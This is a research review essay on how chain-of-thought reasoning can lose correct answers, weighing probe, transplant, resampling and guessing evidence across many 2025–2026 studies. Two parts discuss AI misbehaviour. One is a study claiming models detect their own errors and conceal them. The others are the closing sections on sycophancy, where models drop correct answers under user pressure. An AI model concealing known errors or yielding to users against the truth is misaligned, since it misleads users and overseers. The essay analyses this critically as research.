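The meaning of a direction can also change as a text goes on. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions, each with an answer. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell true answers from false ones. The probe worked well on new questions with no preceding conversation. They then put a short conversation before the questions, in which the user announces that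 it is "opposite day" and tells the model to answer everything the wrong way round. After a few exchanges, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

That probe may have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained new probes that also had to work on opposite day. They then replayed two longer conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The new probes kept working on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but their results flipped on questions about the conversation's topic. A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

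A conversation that pushes a model into a role differs from a chain of thought, so ordinary reasoning may not flip probes this way. Researchers might check that a probe still works late in a text by testing it there on other questions, but the probe in these conversations would have passed that check because it failed only on the topic under discussion.

A stronger test of whether the answer was lost is to train a new probe on hidden states from the end of reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer. If the new probe finds the right answer where the old one didn't, the information moved or changed form. If several kinds of probe fail on these states but succeed on similar chains that ended correctly, overwriting becomes more plausible, though a better probe could still find the answer.

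### Information that can be read and information the model uses

Even a perfect probe may detect information that has no influence on the model's answer. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention, such as the steering by Cox and colleagues.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this kind of test on a signal for error. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the last token of a complete chain, whether the chain had reached a wrong answer. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the probe achieved an AUROC of 0.953 on held-out mathematics problems. The model's own confidence ratings were much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for right ones.

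After the first step of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was already 0.787, while a classifier that saw only the words of that step reached 0.59. The researchers conclude that the model detects its errors and conceals them. A more modest explanation is that the hidden states reflect how hard the problem is, which would let the probe predict many errors before the model has made any.

To control for difficulty, they compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. Wrong chains had higher error scores in all four ordinary models in this comparison, though only slightly higher in the 14-billion-parameter one. There was no such difference in the one reasoning model they tested, a small model trained to imitate R1, but only 14 of its problems had both right and wrong chains. The signal also varied with model size, and was clearly weaker in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models (0.669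 and 0.762) than in most of the others. Difficulty therefore doesn't fully explain the early signal, but it could explain a good part of it.

The researchers then tried to use the signal in four ways, on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

- They steered the hidden states away from the error direction. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and the strongest setting cost the smaller model 6.
- They generated several attempts per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 attempts from the smaller model, this gave 62% right answers, compared with 56% for a random attempt and 75% for the most common answer. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems.
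- They had the model revise its answers. Revising every answer cost 3 points, and even revising only the answers known to be wrong gained just 1.
- They copied hidden states from right chains into new runs. In the smaller model this cut accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new states cut it to zero.

Yuan and colleagues call the signal diagnostic but not causal, and compare it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but can't cure it. But one result in the last group of experiments suggests a causal effect, since subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 15 problems, so the gain may be just two more correct answers.

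The failures are good evidence that this signal is hard to exploit, but weaker evidence that the model itself doesn't use it. Blending in foreign hidden states made the output incoherent, so that experiment can't show whether the model was using the signal. In the steering test, the researchers steered along the probe's weights. But as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* explains, those weights also serve to cancel noise and generally don't point from one group of hidden states to the other. Steering along them can therefore have little effect even if the model relies on the difference between the groups.

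### Pushing a model to the right answer

Some interventions do change the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* extends the transplant study by Mehrafarin and colleagues from arithmetic to 25 tasks. For each question, the researchers sorted the hidden states transplanted from the chain of thought by whether they led to the right answer. They averaged each group and computed

$$d = c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-},$$

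where $c^{+}$ is the average of the successful states and $c^{-}$ the average of the others. Then they rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt until it pointed along $d$.

With this one change, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%. Its accuracy with a full chain of thought was 69%. The model also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both when answering directly and when reasoning first. At first sight, it seems to have had the means to answer most of the questions it failed.

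However, the researchers used the answer key to decide which hidden states counted as successful. On a true-or-false question whose answer is "true", any state that makes the model say "true" counts as successful, even if it carries no knowledge. The directions also didn't generalise. Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%, and a program trained to predict the direction from the question alone did no better. The result shows that some change to the hidden state usually produces the right answer, but the researchers needed to know the answer to find that change.

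Transplants are much less likely to produce the right answer by luck in arithmetic, where the answer can be any number, but they often seem to work there by getting the model to reason. In the original study, Mehrafarin and colleagues found that hidden states from verbs in Llama's chains led to the right answer 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for states from the numbers going into a calculation. The verb states also more often made the model write out its steps in the direct run. States from the first quarter of the chain worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for states from the last quarter. If the transplants mainly delivered a stored answer, late states should work better, because the model has finished more of the calculation by then. A successful transplant may therefore mean that the model solved the problem during the direct run, not that it already knew the answer when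 it stated a wrong one.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, come closest to comparing what a model represents with what it says, with and without reasoning. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted errors in the earlier steps, such as a result that was one too high, ten times too large, or in the wrong unit. The model had to continue from there. A linear probe predicted whether the text contained a planted error.

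It did so almost perfectly in every model tested, with an AUROC above 0.98. Yet the same probe was no better than chance, at 0.47 to 0.53, at predicting whether the planted error would make the model's final answer wrong. Goel and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B both with and without its thinking mode, which writes a chain of thought before the answer:

| Measure for Qwen3-4B | Thinking off | Thinking on |
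|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUROC for planted errors | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| Right answers on clean problems | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| Right answers on problems with a planted error | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Average tokens written after a planted error | 18.4 | 89.5 |

The information about the error stays as clear as before, while accuracy collapses. Although this looks at first like unused knowledge, the researchers claim only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it or fails to use it.

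The probe detects only whether the text contains an error, not what the right answer is, and it may do so from shallow cues. When the researchers averaged over all the prompt tokens, the probe reached about 0.91 at layer 0, where the model has not yet processed anything and the average reflects only which tokens the prompt contains. Much of the detection could therefore come from unusual numbers and units, although the probe also generalised well to kinds of error missing from its training data.

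A more basic problem with the comparison is that the probe seems to use hidden states from before the model wrote any reasoning, since the study describes taking them from the prompt. The two modes use the same weights and almost the same prompt, so the AUROC would hardly differ between them whatever the reasoning did later. In two further checks, the reported figures for the two modes are identical to the last digit. The result therefore doesn't show that information about the error survived the reasoning.

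Accuracy also fell on clean problems, so the fall needs another explanation. An average of 89.5 tokens is very short for a model in thinking mode. Goel and colleagues don't report a limit on length, but if there was one, many runs would have ended before the model reached an answer and been marked wrong. A model that noticed a planted error might use extra tokens to recheck it and so reach the limit more often, which could explain why accuracy fell furthest on those problems. The software may also have failed to extract some answers from the longer format. Either explanation seems more likely than the possibility that thinking left a 4-billion-parameter model unable to do short arithmetic problems.

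A convincing version of this experiment would let every run finish and would use probes trained on the true answer. It would apply one probe to the hidden states before the reasoning and a separate probe to those just before the model states its answer.

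## Whether the lost answers were known or guessed

A model can change from a correct answer to a wrong one by guessing alone. If someone interrupts its reasoning several times and it guesses each time, an early guess may be right and the last one wrong. Researchers therefore need to check whether the model represented the correct answer before they ask how it was lost.

### What guessing alone produces

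Suppose a question has four options, and the model picks one at random at each of $n$ early checks and again at the end. If the picks are independent, the chance that at least one early pick is right is $1 - 0.75^n$, and the chance that the final pick is wrong is 0.75, so

$$P(\text{loss}) = (1 - 0.75^n) \times 0.75.$$

This comes to about 51% with four early checks and about 69% with nine. A study that counted such cases would report that the model lost the right answer on most questions, even though it never knew any of the answers.

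Someone with the answer key could appear to recover these answers. The prefix method of Caldarella and colleagues stops each chain at the first correct forced answer. With nine early checks and the final answer, that rule would raise the guessing model's accuracy from 25% to 94%. Without the key, nobody could tell which of the ten guesses to keep, so any stopping rule would leave accuracy at 25%.

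Results from Guan and colleagues suggest how much this matters for real models. Full reasoning averaged about 72% accuracy. Using the answer key to choose the best stopping point for each chain raised accuracy to about 81%, while using it to choose one token limit per question, shared by all 16 chains, raised it to only about 76%. Luck inflates the 76% figure much less, because each limit has to work for 256 answers instead of 16. But the shared limit also misses some real losses, since different chains can go wrong at different points, so the true gain may lie between these two gains.

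Real answers are not independent guesses. On multiple-choice questions, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that about half the forced answers never changed at all, whereas ten independent guesses among four options would all agree about four times in a million. To allow for this, suppose that at each check the model guesses afresh with probability $r$ and otherwise repeats its previous answer. A wrong answer then stays wrong with probability $1 - r/4$, and

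$$P(\text{loss}) = 0.75 \times \left[1 - (1 - r/4)^n\right].$$

With nine early checks, this gives 28% for $r = 0.2$ and 15% for $r = 0.1$. Persistence makes false losses rarer, but a model with no knowledge still produces many of them. Because of persistence, very frequent checks also add fewer false losses than the first formula implies. In 240 mathematics chains, Zhou, Rong and Lin found 5 losses when they checked every 1,024 tokens, 5 at every 512 and 7 at every 256.

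A model can also have partial information about the answer. If it has ruled out two of the three wrong options and picks at random between the remaining two options each time, a test with nine early checks will find a loss almost 50% of the time.

Ballon and colleagues compared one answer before reasoning with one after it, and their results can be used to estimate roughly how many of the observed losses luck could explain. A model in the middle of their range got about 36% of GPQA Diamond questions right before reasoning and 61% after. If the model either knows an answer and keeps it, or guesses evenly among the four options, it must know about 15% of the answers and guess another 21% correctly to score 36%. After reasoning, it is wrong on 39% of all questions, which is 46% of those it didn't know at the start. If the lucky guesses fare no better than the rest, 46% of that 21% will go from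 right to wrong. That is about 10% of all questions, which is within the observed range of 7% to 11%.

For MMLU-Pro, with ten options and accuracies of 45% and 70%, the same calculation predicts losses of 3%, and the observed losses were 4% to 5%. Lucky guesses could therefore explain all the losses on GPQA Diamond and all but a small part of those on MMLU-Pro. That unexplained part may be even smaller, because some MMLU-Pro questions have fewer than ten options and are easier to guess.

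### The fragile correctness study

A 2026 study posted on an online forum looked for "fragile correctness", its author's term for a state in which a model favours the right answer but further reasoning can lead it to a different one. The author ran Gemma 4 12B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, spread evenly across subjects, and all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The author then cut each chain of reasoning at every tenth of its length and forced the model to answer at each cut, following the procedure of Ballon and colleagues.

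| Questions | Any loss | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12.2% | 3.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 14.9% | 4.3% |

"Any loss" means the model gave the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. "Normalised loss", the study's stricter category, covers fewer than a third of those cases.

The author accepts that guessing could explain the 14.9%. By the first formula, independent guessing on 42% of the GPQA Diamond questions would be enough to produce every loss there, even if the model lost no known answers. For MMLU-Pro, guessing on 22% would be enough.

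To see whether the losses were accidents, the author reran the affected questions from the beginning. The model lost the right answer again in 46.8% of cases, far more often than on questions it had originally finished correctly or got wrong throughout. This shows that losses cluster on particular questions, but guessing would also have this effect, because a model that has to guess on a question in one run will probably have to guess on it in the next. In the examples above, a guessing model with nine checks had loss rates from 15% to 69%, depending on how persistent its answers were, and 46.8% is well inside that range.

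In about a quarter of the original cases (25.2% and 24% in the study's two figures), the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.9 during the rerun and then lost it. This is better evidence that the model knew the answer, because a model torn between options should not be so confident. But a model might become confident in each option in turn as it examines it.

Researchers could test whether a model knew or guessed the lost answers by looking at four-option questions that it ultimately got wrong. Each question has three options that the model didn't finally choose, one right and two wrong. A model with no knowledge should hold each of the three with high confidence equally often, so if the model being tested holds the right one more often than the others, luck can't explain the difference.

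### Resampling from the right answer

A reader of the study suggested testing this more directly by keeping the chain of thought up to the point where the forced answer was right, removing the text that forced the answer, and sampling several continuations. The reader argued that if most continuations end in a wrong answer, the correct state really was fragile.

The author agreed that such a result would add some evidence but doubted that it would settle whether the model had known the answer or guessed it. On a hard question, the model might guess correctly at some point. Continuations from that point would mostly end in wrong answers, just as they would if the model had known the answer and lost it.

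The author is right that sampling continuations is not enough, but a second measurement can fill the gap. Zhou, Rong and Lin distinguish two probabilities at any point in a chain. The first, $\pi$, is the chance that an answer forced now would be right. The second, $\Phi$, is the chance that the model will finish with the right answer if it continues. For any rule that decides when to stop, the average gain in accuracy is the average of

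$$\pi - \Phi$$

at the points where it stops. A lucky guess might have $\pi = 0.3$ and $\Phi = 0.3$, in which case stopping gains nothing. A known answer that the model tends to abandon might have $\pi = 0.95$ and $\Phi = 0.4$. Researchers can tell these apart by forcing many new answers at the same point as well as sampling many continuations. The new answers are essential, because the original one led them to choose that point and is right by selection.

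The resampling experiment that Zhou, Rong and Lin ran on MATH-500 comes close to this. They forced one answer at each of their 379 points by taking the most likely token each time, and counted a right answer as certain. If some of those answers were lucky guesses, the measured loss of 3.6 percentage points would overstate how much knowledge was lost. Free-form mathematical answers are hard to guess, though, and sampling the forced answers at random instead changed accuracy by only 0.7 points. These losses are therefore more likely than those on multiple-choice questions to involve answers that the model had worked out.

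The losses also tended to recur on particular problems. When the researchers generated eight new chains for each of 367 problems, five problems had a loss in at least five chains, and ten problems produced 40% of all the losses. If every problem had the same risk, none would be expected to have losses in five or more chains. This pattern could occur if the model had the correct answer and often abandoned it, or if it gave similar weight to two candidate answers.

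Small samples make these cases harder to classify. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that a model with a true success rate of 50% will be right in at least three of four attempts 31% of the time. Bulut took 148 cases in which a small model had succeeded in one to three of four attempts and increased the number of attempts to eight. The model succeeded at most twice in 55 cases and at least six times in 38. In the other 55 it succeeded three to five times, which neither "knew" nor "guessed" describes well.

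Resampling can also locate the step at which a chain goes wrong. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) tracks the chance of success from successive points in a chain and finds very sharp drops at some of them. Such a drop suggests that the chain went wrong there, but it does not necessarily mean that the model lost an answer it knew. This chance is $\Phi$, and Zhou, Rong and Lin show that its expected change at every step is zero, however harmful or helpful the reasoning is. The exact value of $\Phi$ is already an average over everything the model might do next, so drops in some continuations balance rises in others. A fall from 50% to zero may only mean that an uncertain model settled on the wrong candidate. To show that the model lost a known answer, researchers would also need to force it to answer repeatedly from just before the drop.

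*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a finished chain partway through, generates a new ending, and finds that the original answer reappears more often if it was right. Repetition is therefore a useful sign of reliability. But this result compares answers to different questions, and most right answers come from easy questions, where the model would repeat its answer anyway. The pattern alone doesn't show that a right answer is more stable than a wrong one on the same question.

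### Stopping when a probe predicts a loss

A practical test that avoids some of these difficulties is to use a probe on the hidden states to detect when the model has the right answer and is about to lose it. If the hidden states contain this information, stopping the model at that point should raise accuracy. Guessing can't produce such a gain on new questions, because nothing in a random guess indicates whether it is right.

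The author of the fragile correctness study tried this on Gemma 4 12B with linear probes for four outcomes:

- The current answer is right.
- The answer will change later.
- The answer will change to a wrong one.
- The current answer is right and the final one will be wrong.

The training data came from 150 questions, of which 50 were losses, 50 ended right and 50 stayed wrong. Ten runs per question and nine checkpoints per run gave 13,500 examples. The author trained the probes on every fourth layer.

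The probe for any change of answer was the most accurate but the least useful for deciding when to stop, since many changes are improvements. The probe for an impending loss was the most useful, raising accuracy by at most 5.2% on questions with any loss and 8.3% on those with a normalised loss.

These gains are small, and they come from questions that the author selected because the model had lost the right answer on them. Stopping early is more likely to help and less likely to hurt on such questions than on others. If the figures are percentage points, a gain of 5.2 points on 14.9% of questions adds about 0.8 points overall, before subtracting any losses on the other questions. The figures are also the best across several layers, which makes them more likely to reflect luck. The study therefore does not show that the probe would raise accuracy on an ordinary mix of questions or work on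 another model.

The probe may also have learned to recognise questions instead of moments when the model was about to go wrong. Bulut explains how this can happen. To calculate an AUROC, researchers compare successful attempts with failed ones. If $\lambda$ is the share of these comparisons in which both attempts are at the same problem, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{same problem}} + (1 - \lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{different problems}}.$$

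A probe that recognises only the difficulty of a problem scores exactly 0.5 on the first part but can do very well on the second. With one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero and the AUROC can't show whether the probe detected anything about the attempt itself. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a chain. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 over all attempts but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. The fragile correctness study has ten runs for each of its 150 questions, so it could make the same comparison.

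The weak results don't prove that the model lacked the knowledge. Only 1,085 of the 13,500 examples (8%) were positive cases for the most useful probe, and in most of them, according to the paper, the model had little confidence in the right answer. A larger and cleaner set of examples might produce a better probe.

Zhou, Rong and Lin also failed to improve accuracy with a trained alarm, which stopped the model when the alarm predicted that the current answer would get worse. Accuracy fell from 77.3% to 74.5% for their 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 73.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Each drop amounts to only about three chains, so the alarm may have been useless rather than harmful. They also replayed dozens of other stopping rules on the same chains, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Early exit can still save computation with little loss of accuracy,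 even when the model would not have lost a correct answer by continuing.

### Hidden states chosen with the answer key

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) altered one hidden state before the model answered directly. With this change, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 1,192 of the 1,867 questions (64%) that it had failed both with and without a chain of thought. Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 1,014 of 1,441 (70%).

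One question listed a trumpet, four trombones, an accordion, a clarinet, a violin and a drum. Llama counted eight instruments when it answered directly and six when it reasoned first. With the altered hidden state, it listed all nine, naming the trombone four times, and gave the right total. It seems to have counted them again rather than retrieved a number it already had.

These rescues depended on the answer key, which the researchers used to pick out the successful states in each chain. On average, 17% of the states from Llama's chains and 28% of those from Qwen's gave the right answer when inserted into the direct run. The models' direct answers were right 46% and 52% of the time, respectively, so inserting a state chosen at random would have been right less often than using the direct answer.

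Qwen's results on Causal Judgement, a set of yes-or-no questions, show how much the key can contribute. A probe could barely distinguish the successful states from the failed ones on new questions (AUROC 0.52), yet the directions built with the key raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where the key can't simply favour one of two answers, the directions brought no clear improvement over an ordinary chain of thought. Llama scored 86% with the directions and 85% with a chain of thought, and Qwen scored 83% and 90%.

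A fair control would be to pick a wrong option for each question, sort the same hidden states by whether they led to that option, and build a direction in the same way. If the model then gave the wrong option as often as it gave the correct answer in the original rescues, those rescues would show how easy the model is to steer towards an answer and be little evidence of what it knew.

The study offers some evidence that the key may not be necessary. Across all 25 tasks, probes could predict which states would work on held-out questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. The researchers checked that the probes were not just detecting a state's position in the chain. But their checks don't rule out Bulut's objection, since a probe could score well by recognising questions on which many states work. Picking states with such a probe and measuring accuracy on new questions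 would properly test whether the answers can be recovered without the key.

The earlier transplant study by Mehrafarin and colleagues includes a test that relies much less on the key, because it uses the same relative position and layer for every GSM8K problem. When Llama had plenty of room to write, transplanting states from the best single location, in the first quarter of the chain, led to the right answer on up to 80% of the problems. Llama solved 84.6% with an ordinary chain of thought, so the transplant may just have started it reasoning. With fewer than 25 tokens, it had little room to work anything out, and states from the last quarter of the chain did best. But the researchers had to search at least 50 locations to get that result, which suggests that the chains did not hold a finished answer in any consistent place.

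## Tasks and conditions under which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning usually raises a model's average accuracy, but it seems to lower it on some tasks. Researchers can study these tasks by comparing the same model on the same questions with more and with less reasoning, without settling whether the model knew or guessed each lost answer. Some of the largest reported drops don't come from that comparison, so they are weaker evidence than they seem.

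### Irrelevant material in the question

For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote questions designed to show longer reasoning lowering accuracy. In one set, they tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, add one to five irrelevant statements containing numbers, such as a probability, and then ask how many fruits it has. A second set uses snippets of Python code as the distraction, and the answer in both sets is always two.

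The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the natural setup, they did not specify a length, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shortest responses with the longer ones.

Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on the questions with numbers, in both setups. On the questions with code, it fell to about 80% when the researchers asked for more reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% on questions with five numerical distractors, but only in the natural setup. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

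The natural setup compares responses to the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain R1's drop. But a model may write more in a run because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers asked R1 for longer reasoning, its accuracy on these questions stayed roughly flat. The smaller drop in Opus 4 is therefore better evidence that length itself lowers accuracy.

The same problem affects the study's logic puzzles, in which a set of clues determines who has what. When models chose how long to reason, longer responses were less accurate for most models, yet at least three models, including Opus 4, did better when the researchers asked them to reason more. In a third task, models predicted students' grades from several features, some of them misleading. Several models relied more on the misleading features when they reasoned longer, but including a few worked examples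 in the prompt largely corrected this.

When Gema and colleagues read the reasoning on the counting questions, they found that models first focused on the distractors, then considered the simple answer, and finally returned to the distractors. The models seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt, which is sensible on most questions. The right answer appears to have been displaced, but the evidence comes only from the reasoning text and the final answers. No probe tested whether "two" could still be read from the hidden states at the end.

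Familiar wording could also mislead a model. In a variant that worded the counting question like a famous paradox, o3 was more accurate with more distractors when the researchers controlled its reasoning effort. They suspect that o3 treated the question as a hard problem when it recognised the paradox, and that the extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

These effects depend on fairly special questions. The same models stayed highly accurate with longer reasoning on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM-IC, which also adds irrelevant information.

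The models in the study date from 2025. The closest evidence for a more recent model comes from AutomationBench, a test of office tasks with planted distractors. Claude Opus 5 scored 24% at medium effort and 26% at maximum effort, according to its July 2026 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. More reasoning therefore did no visible harm, but these tasks require much more than ignoring distractors, so the scores are weak evidence of how Opus 5 would do on the counting questions.

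### Tasks that a model can answer at a glance

Some questions need very little working out, and reasoning about them can lead a model to make a mistake. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on small spelling tasks, such as counting the characters in a string or deciding whether it is a palindrome. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B judged 95.2% of the strings in the palindrome task correctly with its thinking mode off and 88.6% with it on. The task has 800 strings, so the model gave a net 53 or so fewer correct answers with thinking on. Formatting doesn't explain the drop, because all its responses in thinking mode were readable.

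One likely cause of Qwen's loss is that models receive tokens, not letters. In these tests, English words average about 3.2 characters per token, compared with 1.9 for strings of random letters. To check a palindrome in writing, the model has to spell out letters that it doesn't receive separately, and a spelling error can make the comparison wrong. Tokens clearly affect accuracy in these tests, since random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons where accuracy clearly differed between English and random strings. But the benchmark scores only final answers, so the spelling explanation remains a guess.

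Spelling a word out can also help. When models counted the characters in English words of six or more tokens, they were right 46% of the time without thinking and 75% with it, although the two groups contained different models. Gemma4-31B did about equally well in both modes on the tasks it had nearly mastered. DeepSeek-R1-32B appeared to gain from thinking on several tasks, but those gains can't be attributed to thinking because the model reasoned in both modes. Its "non-thinking" setting only stopped the software from recording the reasoning separately.

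*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of disadvantage on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. The researchers compared small reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models. They used GPT-4o to mark faults in each response, such as an invalid inference or a skipped step, then calculated a recovery rate, the share of faulty responses that still ended in the right answer.

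| Test | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge questions with pictures) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 | 11.1% | 24.5% |

The researchers suggest that a model can solve many LogiQA2 questions by recognising the form of the argument, so long reasoning adds little. The recovery rate is a poor measure of this, however, because its list of faults includes "lucky guess", which by definition ends in a right answer, and skipping steps, which a short response may do without making an error. An ordinary model that reached the answer at once and explained it only briefly would count as having recovered. The reversal on LogiQA2 may therefore reflect how the two kinds of model write as much as how well they reason.

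The same study has better evidence on whether reconsidering an answer lowers accuracy. The researchers sampled eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared responses to the same problem. In thinking mode, responses in which the model corrected itself were right 27 percentage points more often than those in which it didn't, while expressing doubt made almost no difference to accuracy.

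The 54 cases in which an R1 model reconsidered and abandoned a right answer on AIME may therefore not be typical. GPT-4o had access to the right answer when it labelled the responses, though, so it may have been more likely to label a change as a correction when the change led to that answer. Probes detected several of these behaviours in Qwen3-4B's hidden states, but they were not trained to detect the right answer.

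### Working out what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models three tests of it. HiToM, the hardest, has questions about beliefs nested up to four deep, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan believes. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. The table shows accuracy without reasoning, then with it. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are separate models, while each Qwen3 model ran in both modes.

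| Test | DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | Qwen3-8B, off then on | Qwen3-32B, off then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 69.4%, 54.9% | 55.8%, 48.1% | 58.6%, 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 78.2%, 74.9% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 73.2%, 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 76.3%, 80.1% | 67.4%, 72.9% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

Reasoning helped every pair on ToMBench, hurt every pair on ToMATO, and helped some pairs but hurt others on HiToM. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. When Qwen3-8B was stopped after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made to answer, it scored 70.6%, well above its results in either thinking or non-thinking mode.

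Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation fails on complex social questions and that reasoning models tend to match the answer options instead of working out the answer. As evidence, they report that R1 and Qwen3-8B improved markedly on HiToM when the questions had no answer options.

Truncated output could also explain the HiToM losses. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the limit. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about where that limit would cut off English text. A response that stops there may never reach an answer. Ending the reasoning at 1,500 tokens would then help because it leaves the model room to reply. The same limit could have hurt o3 more at higher effort, if it applied to that test. A rerun with a much higher limit would show how much of the loss comes from longer reasoning itself.

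On the most deeply nested questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without reasoning, 39 only without it and 49 only with it. Reasoning therefore lost 40% of the answers that the model got right without it, but raised the total from 97 to 107. Some of those 39 may have been guesses, and nobody examined the model's hidden states to check.

### Pressure from a user

Misleading content can also come from the user. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct view to agree with them. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied when this happens in the reasoning of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each test conversation, the user described a personal stake or uncertainty, then asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer.

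Before adding the pressure, Duszenko asked each question ten times in a neutral setting and kept only those that the model got right more than half the time. This is better than checking once, but a model that answers a question correctly six times out of ten will still make some errors on it without any pressure.

Duszenko then cut each chain after every sentence, generated 20 continuations, and counted how many ended in the right answer. This estimates Φ, the chance of finishing right from a given point. The importance of sentence $k$ is

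$$\text{Imp}(s_k) = \Phi_{k-1} - \Phi_k,$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the chance after that sentence. If it is at least 0.5, the sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor.

In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. They then asked what happens at tectonic plate boundaries and suggested that the answer was tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's suggestion. The log-odds of the correct answer fell from 5.4 to −2.4. If these are natural logarithms, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour to about 11 to 1 against.

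In the model that Duszenko examined most closely, such sentences were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. Duszenko used a probe on the last token of the prompt to test whether the agreement was already fixed, and concludes from all four models that it builds up as the model writes. This is evidence against pre-commitment for these questions. The damage still happens early, so the model probably spends much of the later text defending a choice it has already made.

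The claim that a single sentence commits the model is less certain. The study counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses, almost three per response. Each anchor lowers the chance of success by at least 50 percentage points, so a response can't contain more than two unless that chance recovers in between. Either the models repeatedly moved back toward the correct answer, or some of these sentences mattered less than the label "anchor" suggests.

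This study did look at hidden states. Linear probes were 74% to 85% accurate, against 50% for guessing, at distinguishing sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer. Other probes estimated how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the user's suggestion, and accounted for up to 74% of the variation. Both kinds of probe measure the model's current leaning, but they don't test whether the right answer can still be recovered after the model has adopted the user's suggestion.

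Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested newer and larger models on questions about images. They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly, then had a user push a wrong answer without giving new evidence. The user stated the answer flatly, presented it as a belief, expressed great confidence, claimed authority, or said that other people agreed. The user's message came with the question in one setting and after the model's answer in the other.

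The table shows how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer, averaged over the five kinds of pressure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Pressure with the question | Pressure after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% (54.7–64.2) | 54.5% (49.3–59.6) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% (39.5–47.8) | 44.0% (39.5–49.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% (35.7–44.4) | 51.2% (45.7–56.4) |
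| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% (32.5–41.6) | 10.8% (8.7–13.0) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% (14.1–20.3) | 23.6% (19.9–27.5) |

The flat statement was the most effective on average when it came with the question, at 57.9%. Seeing its own earlier reasoning protected Grok but not Claude, which gave in more often after it had answered.

In some of these reversals, the model may have guessed the original correct answer. Each question needed only one correct response to qualify, and the pathology questions had two possible answers. On the mathematics questions, however, Islam and colleagues replaced the reasoning the model wrote under pressure with its original reasoning, and 79.2% of the wrong answers became right again. This is good evidence that the reasoning text drives the answer, but weaker evidence that the model kept the knowledge internally, since the restored text had already led to the right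 answer once.

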